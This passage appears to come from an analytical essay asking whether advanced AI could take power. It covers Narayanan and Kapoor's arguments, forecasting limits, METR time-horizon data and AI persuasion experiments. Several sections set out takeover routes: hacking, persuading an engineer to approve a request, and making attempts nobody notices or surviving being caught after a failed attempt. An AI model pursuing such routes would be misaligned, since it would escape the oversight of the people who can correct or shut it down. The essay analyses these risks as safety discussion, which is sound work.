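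dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, explains how this changes the argument. People who worry about superintelligence tend to treat more capable systems as inevitably more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene a step earlier, by using institutions, incentives and regulation to limit how much power a capable system gets. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from the essay, they also reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

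Their essay adds that modern people differ little from their ancient ancestors biologically, and owe their much greater power to knowledge and tools. If so, people facing a dangerous machine would be more powerful than people are today, because they would have AI tools of their own, including systems nearly as capable as the machine. Those tools would help only if they acted in our interest, and the rest of the argument gives reasons to doubt that they would.

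The first of two main replies is that people will hand over power because they gain from it. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to overcome obstacles that would otherwise slow the spread of AI. The hospital may bar its program from prescribing for years, but it will face pressure to relent if a rival lets its own program prescribe and treats twice as many patients.

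The second reply is that a system might take power that nobody gave it, by breaking into computers or persuading people to help. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous agents. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast episode, Kapoor holds that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to exercise power in the real world. That seems right about a program that only outputs a diagnosis, but it is less reassuring about a system that is good at influencing those choices or getting around them.

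### How far ahead anyone can see

Another objection is that the world is too unpredictable for better planning to help much. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that uncertainty builds up as we look further ahead, until our predictions are useless even with more computing power. He concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

The problem is worse in chaotic systems such as the weather than in a plan with a fixed chance of error at each step, because small errors grow. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees. The forecast is useful for six days. If better instruments make the initial error 1,000 times smaller, it is useful for about 16 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more.

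Even with better instruments than its rivals, a machine's weather forecasts would be far from perfect. But if it could forecast further ahead than rivals who were limited to six days, it could choose a date for crossing the sea further in advance than they could. As Sotala points out, the existence of limits doesn't show that people are near them.

Research on forecasting gives some idea of how far performance can exceed the ordinary human level. In a project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test. The best, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other volunteers. Their forecasts 300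 days ahead were more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead.

They did this with ordinary human brains, often in a few hours a day. Sotala cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations of events usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer model can have thousands of variables. He also notes that what counts as unpredictable can change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

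Some things may remain unpredictable for everyone. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. A superintelligence might do no better than people at predicting who will govern a country in thirty years.

But Kahneman and Klein also describe poker and warfare as activities in which skill helps even though the outcome is highly uncertain. If every hand is for the same stake, a player with a 55% chance of winning each one has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 hands and a better than 99.9% chance after 1,000.

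This works only if she can keep playing after a loss. If she had to leave the table after her first defeat, she would have about a 0.25% chance of winning ten hands in a row. A machine that people would shut down after one failed attempt to gain power is in the same position, so a small advantage wouldn't be enough. It would need to be nearly certain of success, to make attempts that nobody noticed, or to survive being caught. Unreliable prediction therefore limits a machine most when people are watching closely and can still switch it off.

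### One ability or many

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one general quantity explains why some minds and societies succeed. He thinks they succeed by accumulating many separate tools and pieces of know-how. If he is right, no single discovery about intelligence is likely to put one machine ahead of everyone at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence and add that every mind depends on its surroundings. Most of our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A language model on a server in the desert would achieve nothing without electricity. A machine in conflict with people would have the same weakness as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories.

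Premise 5 doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. An army needs engineers, spies and supplies to win a war, and it doesn't matter whether one talent makes it good at all three. But Hanson's view does affect how the danger would develop. If he is right, machines would probably overtake people in one field at a time, which would give people some warning and let them use AI that is strong in one field to defend against AI that is strong in another. Bostrom describes a system that rises past the human baseline and then past the combined intellect of humanity, which suggests a single threshold, but progress so far has been uneven.

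### What time horizons measure

METR's best-known measurement is of how well AI agents choose actions over long tasks. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each task takes them. They then give an AI agent the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

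*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It reported that OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the best systems were so good at the tasks that METR warned measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

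The models did worse when success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers and reward the model for correct ones. Such checking is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

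The horizons are also longer than those in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, agents succeed about half the time at tasks of around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than an experienced employee would.

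Whether the gap is growing matters more. If agents' horizons in real work stayed at a tenth of their horizons in tests, and both grew tenfold each year, agents could do in real work next year what they can do in tests today. Naam says the gap is growing, because the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time increased much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, but they make it risky to treat an extension of METR's line as a forecast of power.

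A system can also fail every time at some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a plan included a task it always failed, trying again wouldn't help.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. In a struggle for power, people would change the problem while the machine worked on it, and it might take months to learn whether a decision had been wise. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks, because the attacker can usually tell quickly whether an attempt succeeded. METR's results are therefore more worrying for cyberattacks than for long political campaigns.

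### Persuading people to help

A machine that couldn't do something itself might persuade a person to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing AI persuaders, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

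| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

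In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6p relative to the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

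So the AI won by making arguments about as good as those of the best human debaters, but much faster. In terms of the earlier distinction, speed is a means rather than a better choice of actions, but a machine has this means wherever it can send text. If people controlled the channel, they could take the advantage away by limiting how much the system may write.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. Someone who wanted to win an election this way would have to reach voters repeatedly, and the researchers note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive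 it is.

A machine that needed an engineer to approve only one request would have to keep her convinced for just a few minutes. The experiments don't show how likely it would be to succeed. The participants had agreed to chat with a stranger and could lose at most £1, whereas an engineer might know she was dealing with an AI, have rules to follow and be able to ask a colleague before approving anything.
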